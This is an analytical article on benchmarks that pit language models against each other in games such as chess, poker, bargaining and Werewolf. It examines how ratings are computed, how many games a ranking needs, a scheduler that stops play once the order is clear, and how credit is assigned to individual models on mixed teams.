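Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but lost money at poker. Across these ten models, the rank correlation between the two games is only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the poker benchmark, describes chess as a test of strategic reasoning and long-term planning and poker as a test of risk management. The low correlation is consistent with the games testing different things, but it doesn't show that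 they test those particular skills.

Gemini 3 Pro's result may have a much narrower cause, its habit of giving up the big blind. It did so 44% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Such a habit could lose a model a lot of chips in two-player poker, where each player posts a blind in every hand, but may be weak evidence of how well the model reasons under uncertainty. Frequent betting isn't enough to win either, since GPT-5 mini bet on 90% of its hands and came last.

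GPT-5.2's lead has some outside support because it also ranked first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a benchmark in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.

GPT-5.2's score isn't an absolute measure of how well it plays, though. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their superhuman poker program beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 BB/100. GPT-5.2 won by more than twice that margin because its opponents made bigger mistakes, not because it plays better than the superhuman program. The benchmark has every agent play that same program and uses a statistical correction to remove some of the luck.

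### How Grok 4 placed third with three winning records

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted how many matches each model won against each opponent. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents. o3 had a losing record only against GPT-5.2 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three opponents, yet its BB/100 was almost the same as o3's.

A model can lose most of its matches and still win chips overall. If it loses 60 matches by 50 big blinds each and wins 40 by 150 each, it finishes 3,000 big blinds ahead. A big profit from one opponent can also outweigh small losses to several others. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high score to large margins in favourable pairings. It re-raised 57% of its opponents' opening raises, far more than any other model, and this tactic seems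 to have worked best against weak players.

GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of the four losing models' combined losses. A model's place in the table therefore depends a lot on how much it won from GPT-5 mini, and removing that one player could reorder the rest. The two Gemini models did badly against GPT-5 mini, which won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and it probably won many small pots because Gemini 3 Pro folded.

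BB/100 over the whole field is a sensible measure of how much a model can win from a mixed group of opponents, including poor ones. The chips won in each separate pairing would be a better test of sound play, because an optimal player in this game at least breaks even on average against anyone. That test would need more hands, since one pairing contains a ninth of a model's hands and its interval should be about three times as wide as the one in the table.

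### Near-optimal play and revealed cards

The poker prompt, which professional players helped to develop, instructs the model to follow game-theoretically optimal play by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. Optimal play here means a strategy that no opponent can profit from, but it doesn't win as much as possible from weak players. Against an opponent who folds to far too many raises, an optimal player keeps raising at its usual rate, while an exploiting player raises with almost any hand and risks heavy losses if the opponent adjusts. The scores therefore partly reflect how each model interprets the prompt's balance between the two approaches.

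Both players also see each other's private cards after every hand, even when one of them has folded. In ordinary poker, folded cards stay hidden, so a player has to guess from the betting how often an opponent bluffs. A model in Game Arena can count the bluffs in the record it receives, which covers every hand so far in the current 100-hand episode and is reset for the next one.

The researchers made these choices to see how well models adapt to an opponent, whereas traditional computer poker contests mostly treated each hand as independent. But the design also makes the task easier, because it rewards learning quickly from complete information and requires less inference from incomplete information. A model that does well here might do noticeably worse in a normal game. Repeating some pairings with folded cards hidden would show how much this matters, and comparing early with late hands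 in each episode would show whether the models adapt.

### How many games a ranking needs

If two models are equally strong and never draw, the share of n games that one of them wins has a standard error of √(0.25/n). For 40 games that is 0.079, so the share will fall between about 34.5% and 65.5% in 95% of cases. A score of 65.5% corresponds to a lead of about 110 Elo points, so luck alone can make two equal models look that far apart. Draws narrow this range. If half the games are drawn, the margin on either side of 50% shrinks from 15.5 percentage points to about 11.

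When it launched Game Arena, Google said the final rankings would use more than a hundred matches per pair of models. With a hundred games and no draws, the win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or 70 Elo points.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* gives a stricter requirement. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of n independent results is further than ε from its true value:

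P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

A model that is 50 Elo points stronger has an expected score of 0.572, which is 0.072 more than in an even match. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.072 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.072²), or about 356 games per pair. Game Arena played about a ninth as many games per pair in each chess tournament.

The figure of 356 games is reasonable, but partly by accident. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, and the usual formula gives the same margin with about 190 games. But a margin equal to the gap isn't enough to detect the gap reliably. A model that is 50 points stronger would score below 57.2% about half the time, and its interval would then include an even match. Detecting the gap in 80% of attempts would take about 380 games if none were drawn.

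Results against shared opponents also help to place a model, and each model played 400 games per chess tournament, but many of those games were too one-sided to add much information. The information in a game without draws is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger side's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Forty games per pair are plenty to show that Gemini 3 Pro is better than Grok 4, which is rated 552 points lower, but too few to rank models with similar ratings, such as the two Gemini models.

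On the later Game Arena leaderboard, which has newer models, each pair still plays at most 40 chess games. Plomecka and colleagues describe these limits as operational settings, not sample sizes derived from statistics. Cost is an obvious reason for them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) used only four games against each of eight chess engines, because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort often cost more than $15. At $15 a game, playing 356 games for each of the 55 pairs in Game Arena's chess tournament would cost about $294,000, and that covers only one of the two models in each game. Poker costs even more, at about $35.50 per 100-hand episode on the later leaderboard, or roughly $7,100 for a pair that plays the full 200 episodes. Reporting close models as tied would cost much less than playing more games.

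## The ten-game leaderboard: combining many contests into one rating

Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and lost money at poker, so a single ranking of models depends on how much each game counts. The later Game Arena leaderboard combines ten games. As of November 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes, according to Plomecka and colleagues.

Five of the games are played in full view of both sides: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which each side tries to join all its pieces into one group. Three others, poker, Dark Hex and a bargaining game, involve hidden information. In the last two, Word Association and Coin Game, two copies of one model play two copies of another. Word Association resembles Codenames, and in Coin Game teammates collect coins on a grid but cannot talk to each other.

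### From ten kinds of score to one

The games keep score in chips, boxes, coins or the value of a deal. To make these scores comparable, the leaderboard reduces every episode to a win (1), a draw (0.5) or a loss (0), and then fits one Bradley–Terry strength per model to all ten games at once. Each episode in a game with N episodes gets a weight of 1/N, so every game has a total weight of 1. Poker had 29,932 episodes and chess 8,838, so without this weighting poker would count more than three times as much as chess.

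Games with equal weight can still affect the combined rating unequally. Chess ratings span 1,648 points from best to worst and bargaining ratings only 317, because the better chess player wins much more reliably. Being good at chess can therefore raise the combined rating more than being good at bargaining. *SocialGym* (2026), which rates ten models over 18 social games, reports a similar imbalance. Its overall rating closely follows the ratings in games with hidden roles, while the models rank rather differently in games whose payoffs fit in a small table.

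The reduction also discards the size of each win. A poker episode lasts 100 hands, and a model that finishes one chip ahead gets the same credit as one that finishes thousands ahead. Grok 4's third place in the earlier poker tournament came from a few large profits, which this method would mostly ignore. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a leaderboard of fifty games played for chips, also computed its ranking from wins and losses instead of chip margins, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.77.

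Reducing results to wins, losses and draws distorts bargaining, a general-sum game, the most. Two models divide books, hats and basketballs. Each is told only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose a model can either accept a deal worth 5 to it and 6 to its opponent, or end the talks without a deal. Accepting earns it 5 instead of 0, but if the higher payoff counts as the win, accepting is a loss on the leaderboard and failing to agree is a draw. Two models that find a deal worth 9 to each also get only a draw.

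### The November 2026 ratings

The table gives the six highest combined ratings, along with each model's best and worst placing in a single game:

| Model | Rating (95% interval) | Best placing | Worst placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 (416.2–431.6) | 1st in six games | 39th, Dots and Boxes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 (354.3–368.1) | 2nd in two games | 11th, checkers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 (348.6–363.5) | 1st, Dots and Boxes | 15th, Coin Game |
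| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 (306.1–320.8) | 1st, poker | 18th, Dark Hex |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 (276.5–290.1) | 1st, Coin Game | 16th, Four in a Row |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 (271.6–285.2) | 4th, Dots and Boxes | 19th, Dark Hex |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.59. Based on the combined ratings, Carbon's expected score against GPT-6 Luna, which ranks last overall with 77.8, is 0.88. But Carbon is the worst of all 39 models at Dots and Boxes, and its expected score against Luna based on the ratings for that game is only 0.37. Carbon also used about 46,000 tokens per turn there, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have run into a time or length limit, in which case its last place would reflect the harness more than its play.

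The top three models haven't played poker, because the poker data stop in early October, so their combined ratings are based on nine games. Leaving out the 13 models that didn't play all ten games barely changes the ranking of the other 26, but that check can't show how the top three would do at poker.

Plomecka and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the recorded episodes 500 times and refitting the ratings each time. The intervals average about 14 points wide, and only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking have clearly different ratings. The intervals account for luck in the recorded episodes but not for the choice of games or harness, which can matter much more. When eight models re-entered under an updated harness, their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.6 to 146.9. New opponents may explain part of the increase, but the ratings of the 15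 models that kept their old entries changed by between −27 and +19 points over the same period.

Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the games, including giving each category of game equal weight, averaging each model's rank across games, and pooling all episodes without weights. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.916 to 0.946, so the alternatives reversed 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs. Five of the six kept the same four models on top, and the sixth swapped GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5.

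This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights. But all six methods use the same wins, draws and losses and average over the same pool, so they could agree even if there were a problem with those results or that pool.

### Stopping once the order is clear

Because one-sided matchups add little information, a program called the scheduler decides which pairs should keep playing. It handles each game separately. About every four minutes, it fits strengths to the results so far and calculates a confidence q in each pair's order:

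q = Φ(|d| / s)

Here d is the difference between the two fitted strengths, s is its standard error, and Φ is the same normal cumulative probability as in TrueSkill. In chess, a pair normally plays 20 games in each seat order. Once q passes 0.95, the scheduler lowers that target to

20 × (1 − x³), where x = 20 × (q − 0.95)

and rounds down. A lead of two standard errors gives q = 0.977 and a target of 16 games. A lead of three gives q = 0.9987 and a target of 1. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again and play resumes.

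Full quotas would have required 384,200 episodes, not counting pairs that never met because one model had been retired. The scheduler skipped 61.7% of these episodes and cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other still played 95.6% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

Plomecka and colleagues disclose a counting error in the two team games. An episode with two players on each side contains four pairs of opponents, and the scheduler counted it as four results instead of one. Quadrupling the number of results roughly halves the standard error, so a lead of 1.5 standard errors would look like a lead of 3. Under the rule above, that difference cuts the target from 20 episodes to 1.

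The error hardly affects the main result, because the other eight games saved 61.9%. Even if the team games had saved nothing, the total saving would be 53.3%, and the researchers project 58.9% with correct counting. The published ratings count each team episode once, so the error didn't inflate any result, but it left the team games with less evidence than the scheduler was supposed to collect.

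To test whether skipping games changes the ranking, the researchers used records from an earlier, complete chess round-robin in which 18 models played 40 games per pair, or 6,120 in total. They replayed the scheduler on these records 200 times, serving each pair's games in a different random order. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly over all pairs. It also found the same top five every time, compared with 54.5% of the time for the even spread.

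The scheduler estimated the gaps between models no better than the even spread did, with a typical error of 36 points against 34. It also usually reversed the top two models, but the full tournament had separated them by only 6.7 points, well within the noise. This check exists only for chess, and it tests the ranking within one game, which is much easier than combining ten games into one rating.

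In the combined leaderboard, ratings also depend on which pairs play most. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under the scheduler, and the top three ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. They dropped because they played fewer games against weak opponents, not because of luck. For very uneven matchups, the simulated scheduler stopped after two episodes, while the live system had played about seven on average. Each extra game against a weak opponent pushes a strong model's rating up, because the model wins more often than its combined rating predicts. The combined rating underpredicts these wins because a model and its opponent differ by 235 points on average within a game but by only 92 on the combined scale.

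This difference in schedules moved the leaders' ratings by several times the width of their intervals. It would hardly have mattered if a single strength per model described the data well.

### Cycles and copies

A single strength also can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every model has an average score of (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match for each pair even though one model in each pair wins 70% of the time.

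Now add two exact copies of B to the pool and let every pair play equally often:

| Model | Results against the other four | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 against the Bs; 0.3 against C | 0.60 |
| Each B | 0.3 against A; 0.7 against C; 0.5, 0.5 against its copies | 0.50 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 against the Bs; 0.7 against A | 0.40 |

A now leads, although no model's play has changed. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to these scores puts A about 57 points above B, and C about 57 points below B. These ratings give A an expected score of 0.66 against C, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

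*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per player, designed to capture cycles, gave the right winner in all three, but there is no obvious way to rank players described by three numbers each.

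*CHSM8* (2026) reports a narrower cycle in chess. Going by its ratings, a program called Otter scored about 53% against a weakened version of Stockfish, which scored about 65% against one of the paper's own models. That model scored 56% against Otter. The paper warns that its rating intervals are too narrow because one number per program can't account for such results.

General-purpose language models may be less prone to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none in 31,472 games among eight models, and two voting methods that don't assume each model has a single strength gave the same order as Elo. Samples of only 1,000 games contained about two cycles each, so a cycle in a small tournament may well be noise.

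The absence of cycles supports the order of the ranking, but the rating formula also requires win rates to be of particular sizes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the formula A should beat C 84% of the time. If A beats C only 55% of the time, there is still no cycle, but the ratings are wrong and extra copies of B can shift them.

Related models on the ten-game leaderboard may be close to copies of each other, though none are exact copies. Five of the 39 models are versions of Gemini Flash and five are versions of Claude Opus. If the members of a family share a weakness, a model that exploits it gains points from each of them. The games can also be redundant. Experts judged that the five open board games require very similar skills, so half the total weight may go to much the same abilities.

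### Ratings from an equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating method in which adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings. It is based on a game in which two people each choose probabilities for the models and use them to draw one model for a match. If the first person's model beats the second's with probability p, the first person receives ln(p/(1 − p)) and the second loses the same amount. In equilibrium, neither person can do better on average by changing their own probabilities. A model's rating is its average payoff against an opponent drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.

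In the cycle of A, B and C, each model appears a third of the time at equilibrium. A scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 against B, -0.85 against C and 0 against itself, so its rating is 0. B and C also have ratings of 0. If two copies of B are added, the three Bs each appear a ninth of the time. A still faces a B a third of the time, and every rating stays at 0. When there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

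These ratings are harder to interpret. If one model has better than even odds against every other, the equilibrium consists of that model alone, and every other model's rating depends only on how it does against that one. Two weak models might then get the same rating although one regularly beats the other. The Game Arena scheduler would make this worse, because it schedules the fewest games between the leader and weak models, and the weak models' ratings would depend on those games. Ties at the top are also common, since every model in the equilibrium gets the same rating. When Balduzzi and colleagues re-rated 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs.

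The ratings can also be unstable. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost exactly even. If C is very slightly better than A, the three form a cycle and all tie. If A is very slightly better than C, A is unbeaten, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B is rated only on its results against A. This tiny change in the results between A and C lowers B's rating by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points, while an average over the pool would hardly change.

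*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to leaderboards that compare models' answers to users' prompts. It treats evaluation as a three-player game in which one player picks a prompt that separates the models and the other two each pick a model to answer it. The experiment started with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini's Elo rank had fallen a long way by 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500 copies. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, the experiment shows that the equilibrium rankings resist added copies, but not that Gemini deserved first place.

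With three players, choosing an equilibrium becomes difficult because different equilibria can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues compared theirs with 128 others in the same game. The usual rule of spreading the probabilities evenly no longer protects against copies, so they designed a new measure of evenness that accounts for similarity between options. One of their two methods left the top three models tied. The guarantee against copies covers only exact ones, although near-copies shifted the rankings gradually rather than suddenly. Ordinary hardware can handle the calculations for tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts, but larger calculations would be hard. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers another method for games with many players and points out that some earlier extensions of Nash averaging had lost the protection against copies.

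It's also debatable whether a rating should always ignore copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that ignoring repeated tasks is a very restrictive requirement that has some counter-intuitive results. If half of all users ask for help with code, a leaderboard for those users should probably give code more weight, even if many of the prompts are alike. Repeated models are different, because a company shouldn't be able to change how its rivals rank against each other by releasing three versions of one model.

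Replacing the average with an equilibrium would probably do Game Arena more harm than good, because few cycles have been found among language models so far. A simpler safeguard would be to refit the ratings with each model family counted as a single model in total weight, and report which rankings change.

### Skill profiles

Two models can reach the same combined rating through very different games. To show such differences, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers, none of them authors of the paper, to rate how much each game demands of six skills, from 0 to 5:

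| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Reasoning about hidden information | Social reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 |

The experts skipped games they didn't know, so some ratings come from very few people. All 15 rated chess, but Lines of Action and Coin Game had only three raters each. Their overall agreement was 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was much lower for Dark Hex (0.34).

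To build a model's profile, the researchers calculate a score for each skill. They take the model's margin above or below an even score in each game, multiply it by how much the game demands that skill, and average the results over the games the model played. Doing well at chess therefore raises a model's planning score a lot and its language score hardly at all.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show what the profiles add. In the leaderboard's first release, with 23 models, their ratings were 247.0 and 243.3. Opus has the higher scores for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol for hidden information, social reasoning and language. Their direct matches mostly fit this description:

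| Games | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Chess is an exception. The experts rated it the most demanding of the ten games for planning, yet Opus lost all eight chess games to the model with the lower planning score. This suggests that skill at particular games explains at least part of the difference between the models, and perhaps more of it than general planning ability does.

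Differences in how much the models reasoned may also partly explain their profiles. Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games that Opus won, while Sol used just over twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining.

The language scores are even harder to compare. Opus has no Word Association results in the current data, and the experts gave most of the other games a zero for language, so its language score comes almost entirely from bargaining and poker. Sol ranked eighth of 37 models in Word Association. The experts rated that game's language demand at least four times as high as any other game's, so Sol's advantage in language probably comes largely from a game Opus didn't play.

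The profiles are also relative to the pool, because the researchers' last step is to rescale each skill so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose three models have raw scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth model then enters with 0.6, the middle model drops to 0.25 and the former leader to 0.5, though neither has become worse. A score of 1 means only that no model in the pool did better. Gemini 4 Carbon came last in Dots and Boxes, which the experts thought requires planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. It is still at or near the top in all six skills, including those three, because its wins in other games outweigh that result.

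## Werewolf: crediting one player for a team's result

In Game Arena's chess, each model plays alone. In its version of Werewolf, several different models win or lose together, so a model can win because of a teammate or lose despite playing well. Researchers also use the game to study deception because the two werewolves have to hide who they are, but a werewolf can win without lying well.

### One round with eight players

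Two of the eight players are werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The other six make up the village: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role. Suppose Ana and Ben are the werewolves, Cleo is the Seer and Dev is the Doctor.

At night, Dev protects Eva, Cleo learns that Ben is a werewolf, and the werewolves kill Finn, an ordinary villager. In the morning, the moderator announces Finn's death and role. The seven survivors talk, each speaking at most twice. Cleo accuses Ben, who replies that he is the real Seer and that Cleo is a werewolf. The players then vote one after another on whom to exile.

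If the players exile Ben, one werewolf remains against five opponents. If they exile Cleo, two werewolves remain against four, and the village has lost its Seer. The village also learns that Ben lied, because the moderator reveals an exiled player's role. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as opponents.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want the game to test how well models negotiate, build coalitions, deceive, and detect deception. The Seer also has to judge when to speak, because an early accusation helps the village but makes the Seer an obvious target the next night.

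### From GPT-3.5 to Werewolf Arena

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, had seven copies of GPT-3.5 play Werewolf. They gave advice drawn from earlier games only to the village's side, so that the werewolves could serve as a fixed standard. But the werewolves didn't play the same way throughout, because their use of disguise also changed as their opponents gained experience.

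*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used Avalon, a related game in which a good team tries to complete missions and a hidden evil team tries to sabotage them. GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games on the good side, compared with 38.2% for a simple rule-based program. On the evil side, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% and the program won 61.8%.

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) let players bid for the next turn to speak. One model played all the werewolves and another played the whole village, so credit did not have to be divided between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4, partly because its villagers found GPT-4's wordy messages suspicious, but the two played only ten games. The evidence that the rules were fair to both sides was also limited. When most models played against themselves, each side won 40–60% of the games, but each model played only five, so each side won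 two or three.

Bailis and colleagues also simulated the game with random votes and no discussion, and the village won 1.2% of the time. They report that a village that always believes its Seer wins 100% of the time. That can't be right for the procedure they published, because the werewolves kill the Seer on the first night in about one game in seven.

*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a later benchmark built on this design, gives each of seven models separate ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in the benchmark, according to The Decoder.

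### When the better player wins less often

Mixed teams make a raw win rate much harder to interpret. Suppose an average player wins 40% of games as a werewolf, 70% as a villager with a strong Seer and 50% as a villager with a weak one. Model A is average. Model B is better and wins 5 percentage points more in every situation, but it draws worse roles and teammates:

| | Wins as werewolf | Wins as villager, strong Seer | Wins as villager, weak Seer | Wins in 100 games |
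|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 20 | 42 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 60 |
| Model B | 18 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 22 of 40 | 55 |

The worse model finishes 5 points ahead.

Game Arena's tournament had 31,472 games, so most of this luck should even out. Eight models shared the eight seats in each game, so each averaged 31,472 seats, and with random roles each would be a werewolf in about a quarter of those seats. But a raw win rate would give a model's games as an ordinary villager four times the weight of its games as Seer, and it wouldn't show which role the model plays badly.

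### Splitting the rating by role

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculate v(a, r), the share of games that model a's team won when a played role r. They then adapt the three-player game that Liu and colleagues used for prompts, except that the first player picks a role for the two models to play. If the players pick role r and models a and b, the payoffs are:

- v(a, r) − v(b, r) for the player who picked a
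- v(b, r) − v(a, r) for the player who picked b
- |v(a, r) − v(b, r)| for the player who picked the role

The role picker therefore prefers roles in which the models differ most, and a role that every model plays equally well counts for little.

The solution is a correlated equilibrium, a set of probabilities for combinations of one role and two models under which no player gains by departing from the pick drawn for them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the equilibrium that spreads the probabilities most evenly, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium might depend entirely on one role and its noise.

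A model's rating is its average advantage over its opponents, taken across the opponents and roles drawn from this equilibrium. Suppose Seer and werewolf are each drawn half the time. A model wins 60% of its games as Seer, where its opponents win 50%, and 40% as a werewolf, where they win 44%. Its advantage is +10 percentage points as Seer and −4 as a werewolf. Each role counts for half, so these contribute +5 and −2, and the model's rating is +3.

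The method still doesn't isolate one player's contribution to a game. Because v(a, r) is a team's win rate, a Seer gets credit when its villagers are sensible enough to believe it. Averaging over many teams removes the luck of having good teammates, but a Seer's score could change if the pool had different villagers.

The adjustment for noise is also odd. Before solving for the equilibrium, the researchers replace each difference in win rates with the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's. As they describe it, they calculate this probability from the spread of a single game's result, √(v(1 − v)), which doesn't shrink as more games are played, so a lead of 55% to 45% becomes a probability of only 0.56, even after thousands of games.

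### Results by role

The table compares the role-based ratings with Elo ratings, which treat each game as a win for every model on the winning team over every model on the losing one:

| Model | Role-based rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144–160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116–132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115–130) |
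| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103–119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89–105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43–59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33–48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

Most role-based ratings are negative, probably because the equilibrium mostly compares models with the strongest ones. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 mini by 151 Elo points, so its team should win about 70% of the time when the two are on opposite teams. In chess, the gap between them was 800 points. A single player has limited influence on the result of a team of two or six, so small gaps in Werewolf don't mean that the models are nearly equal in skill.

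Both methods rank the models in the same order, and OpenSkill, a team rating system similar to TrueSkill, gives broadly the same ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer the role-based rating because its intervals are narrower and because, they argue, OpenSkill and a group version of Elo don't separate the top models well. However, the Elo ratings in the table separate Gemini 3 Pro from Flash, so the main advantage of the role-based rating is its breakdown by role.

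The Gemini 3 models lead in that breakdown, and the researchers describe their contributions as positive in every role, which is hard to reconcile with Flash's negative total. GPT-5 mini does badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when they play the Seer. The researchers suggest this is because the two models can't share what they know without drawing suspicion.

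A negative score as Seer could also come from investigating the wrong players or speaking too early. To look for such causes, Bailis and colleagues counted what happened after each accusation. The village exiled the werewolf after 90.9% of GPT-4o's correct accusations but only 20% of GPT-3.5's, and after 23.1% of GPT-3.5's it exiled the Seer instead. These counts don't isolate the Seer's skill, because GPT-3.5's Seer was talking to GPT-3.5 villagers, which may have responded poorly to correct accusations.

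Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro raised the estimated win rate in every role. The researchers also rated pairs of models as teammates, but the results were inconclusive. They attribute this partly to missing data, because 368 of the 756 comparisons between pairs were empty. However, 336 of those were empty because the study's rules exclude comparisons between pairs that share a model. The results were more likely inconclusive because the differences between pairs were small.

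Plomecka and colleagues describe a ten-game leaderboard that doesn't have to divide credit between teammates, because it leaves out Werewolf and each team consists of copies of one model.

### Balancing the rules

Under the standard rules, the village had a simple winning plan: the Seer reveals their role immediately, and the Doctor protects them every night. To find fairer rules, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules:

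| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| Doctor can't protect themselves | 72.4% |
| Also, fixed speaking and voting order, and no elimination after a tied vote | 60.6% |
| Also, the order rotates, and the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The ban on protecting the same player twice in a row targets the winning plan most directly, but it was added in the last step, where the drop is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came one step earlier, when the order of play and the treatment of ties changed together. The final rules are fairly balanced for Gemini 3 Pro, but they may not be for models that lie better or trust the Seer less.

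### Does a werewolf win by lying well?

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tried to separate a liar's skill from its opponents' gullibility using Mini-Mafia, a game small enough to describe with one formula. A mafioso kills one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote. Since the mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, the villager decides. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, the formula is

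ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference, m − d. If m − d = −1, the mafioso wins 12% of games when v = 2, but the same mafioso wins 50% when v = 0 because the villager votes at random.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%. A mafioso could therefore lie equally well against both and win about half its games against Sonnet 4 but only one in seven against Grok 3 Mini. In one game, Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective and then voted against her, so the mafioso's lie may not have caused the win.

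Costa and Vicente call v "detection", but when m is greater than d, a villager with a higher v is fooled more often. So v measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing speaker, whether or not that speaker is honest.

How well a model plays a role also depends on the rules. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective in Mini-Mafia and revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games. Speaking early has no downside there, because there is no second night when the mafioso could kill the detective. In Game Arena, which does have later nights, GPT-5 Mini did badly as Seer.

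The deceiving side sometimes wins with little deception. In *AvalonBench*, GPT-3.5 played the Assassin, an evil player. If the good team's missions succeed, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. GPT-3.5 won 20 of 30 games, all by identifying Merlin. Light and colleagues suspect that the other players had given themselves away in discussion.

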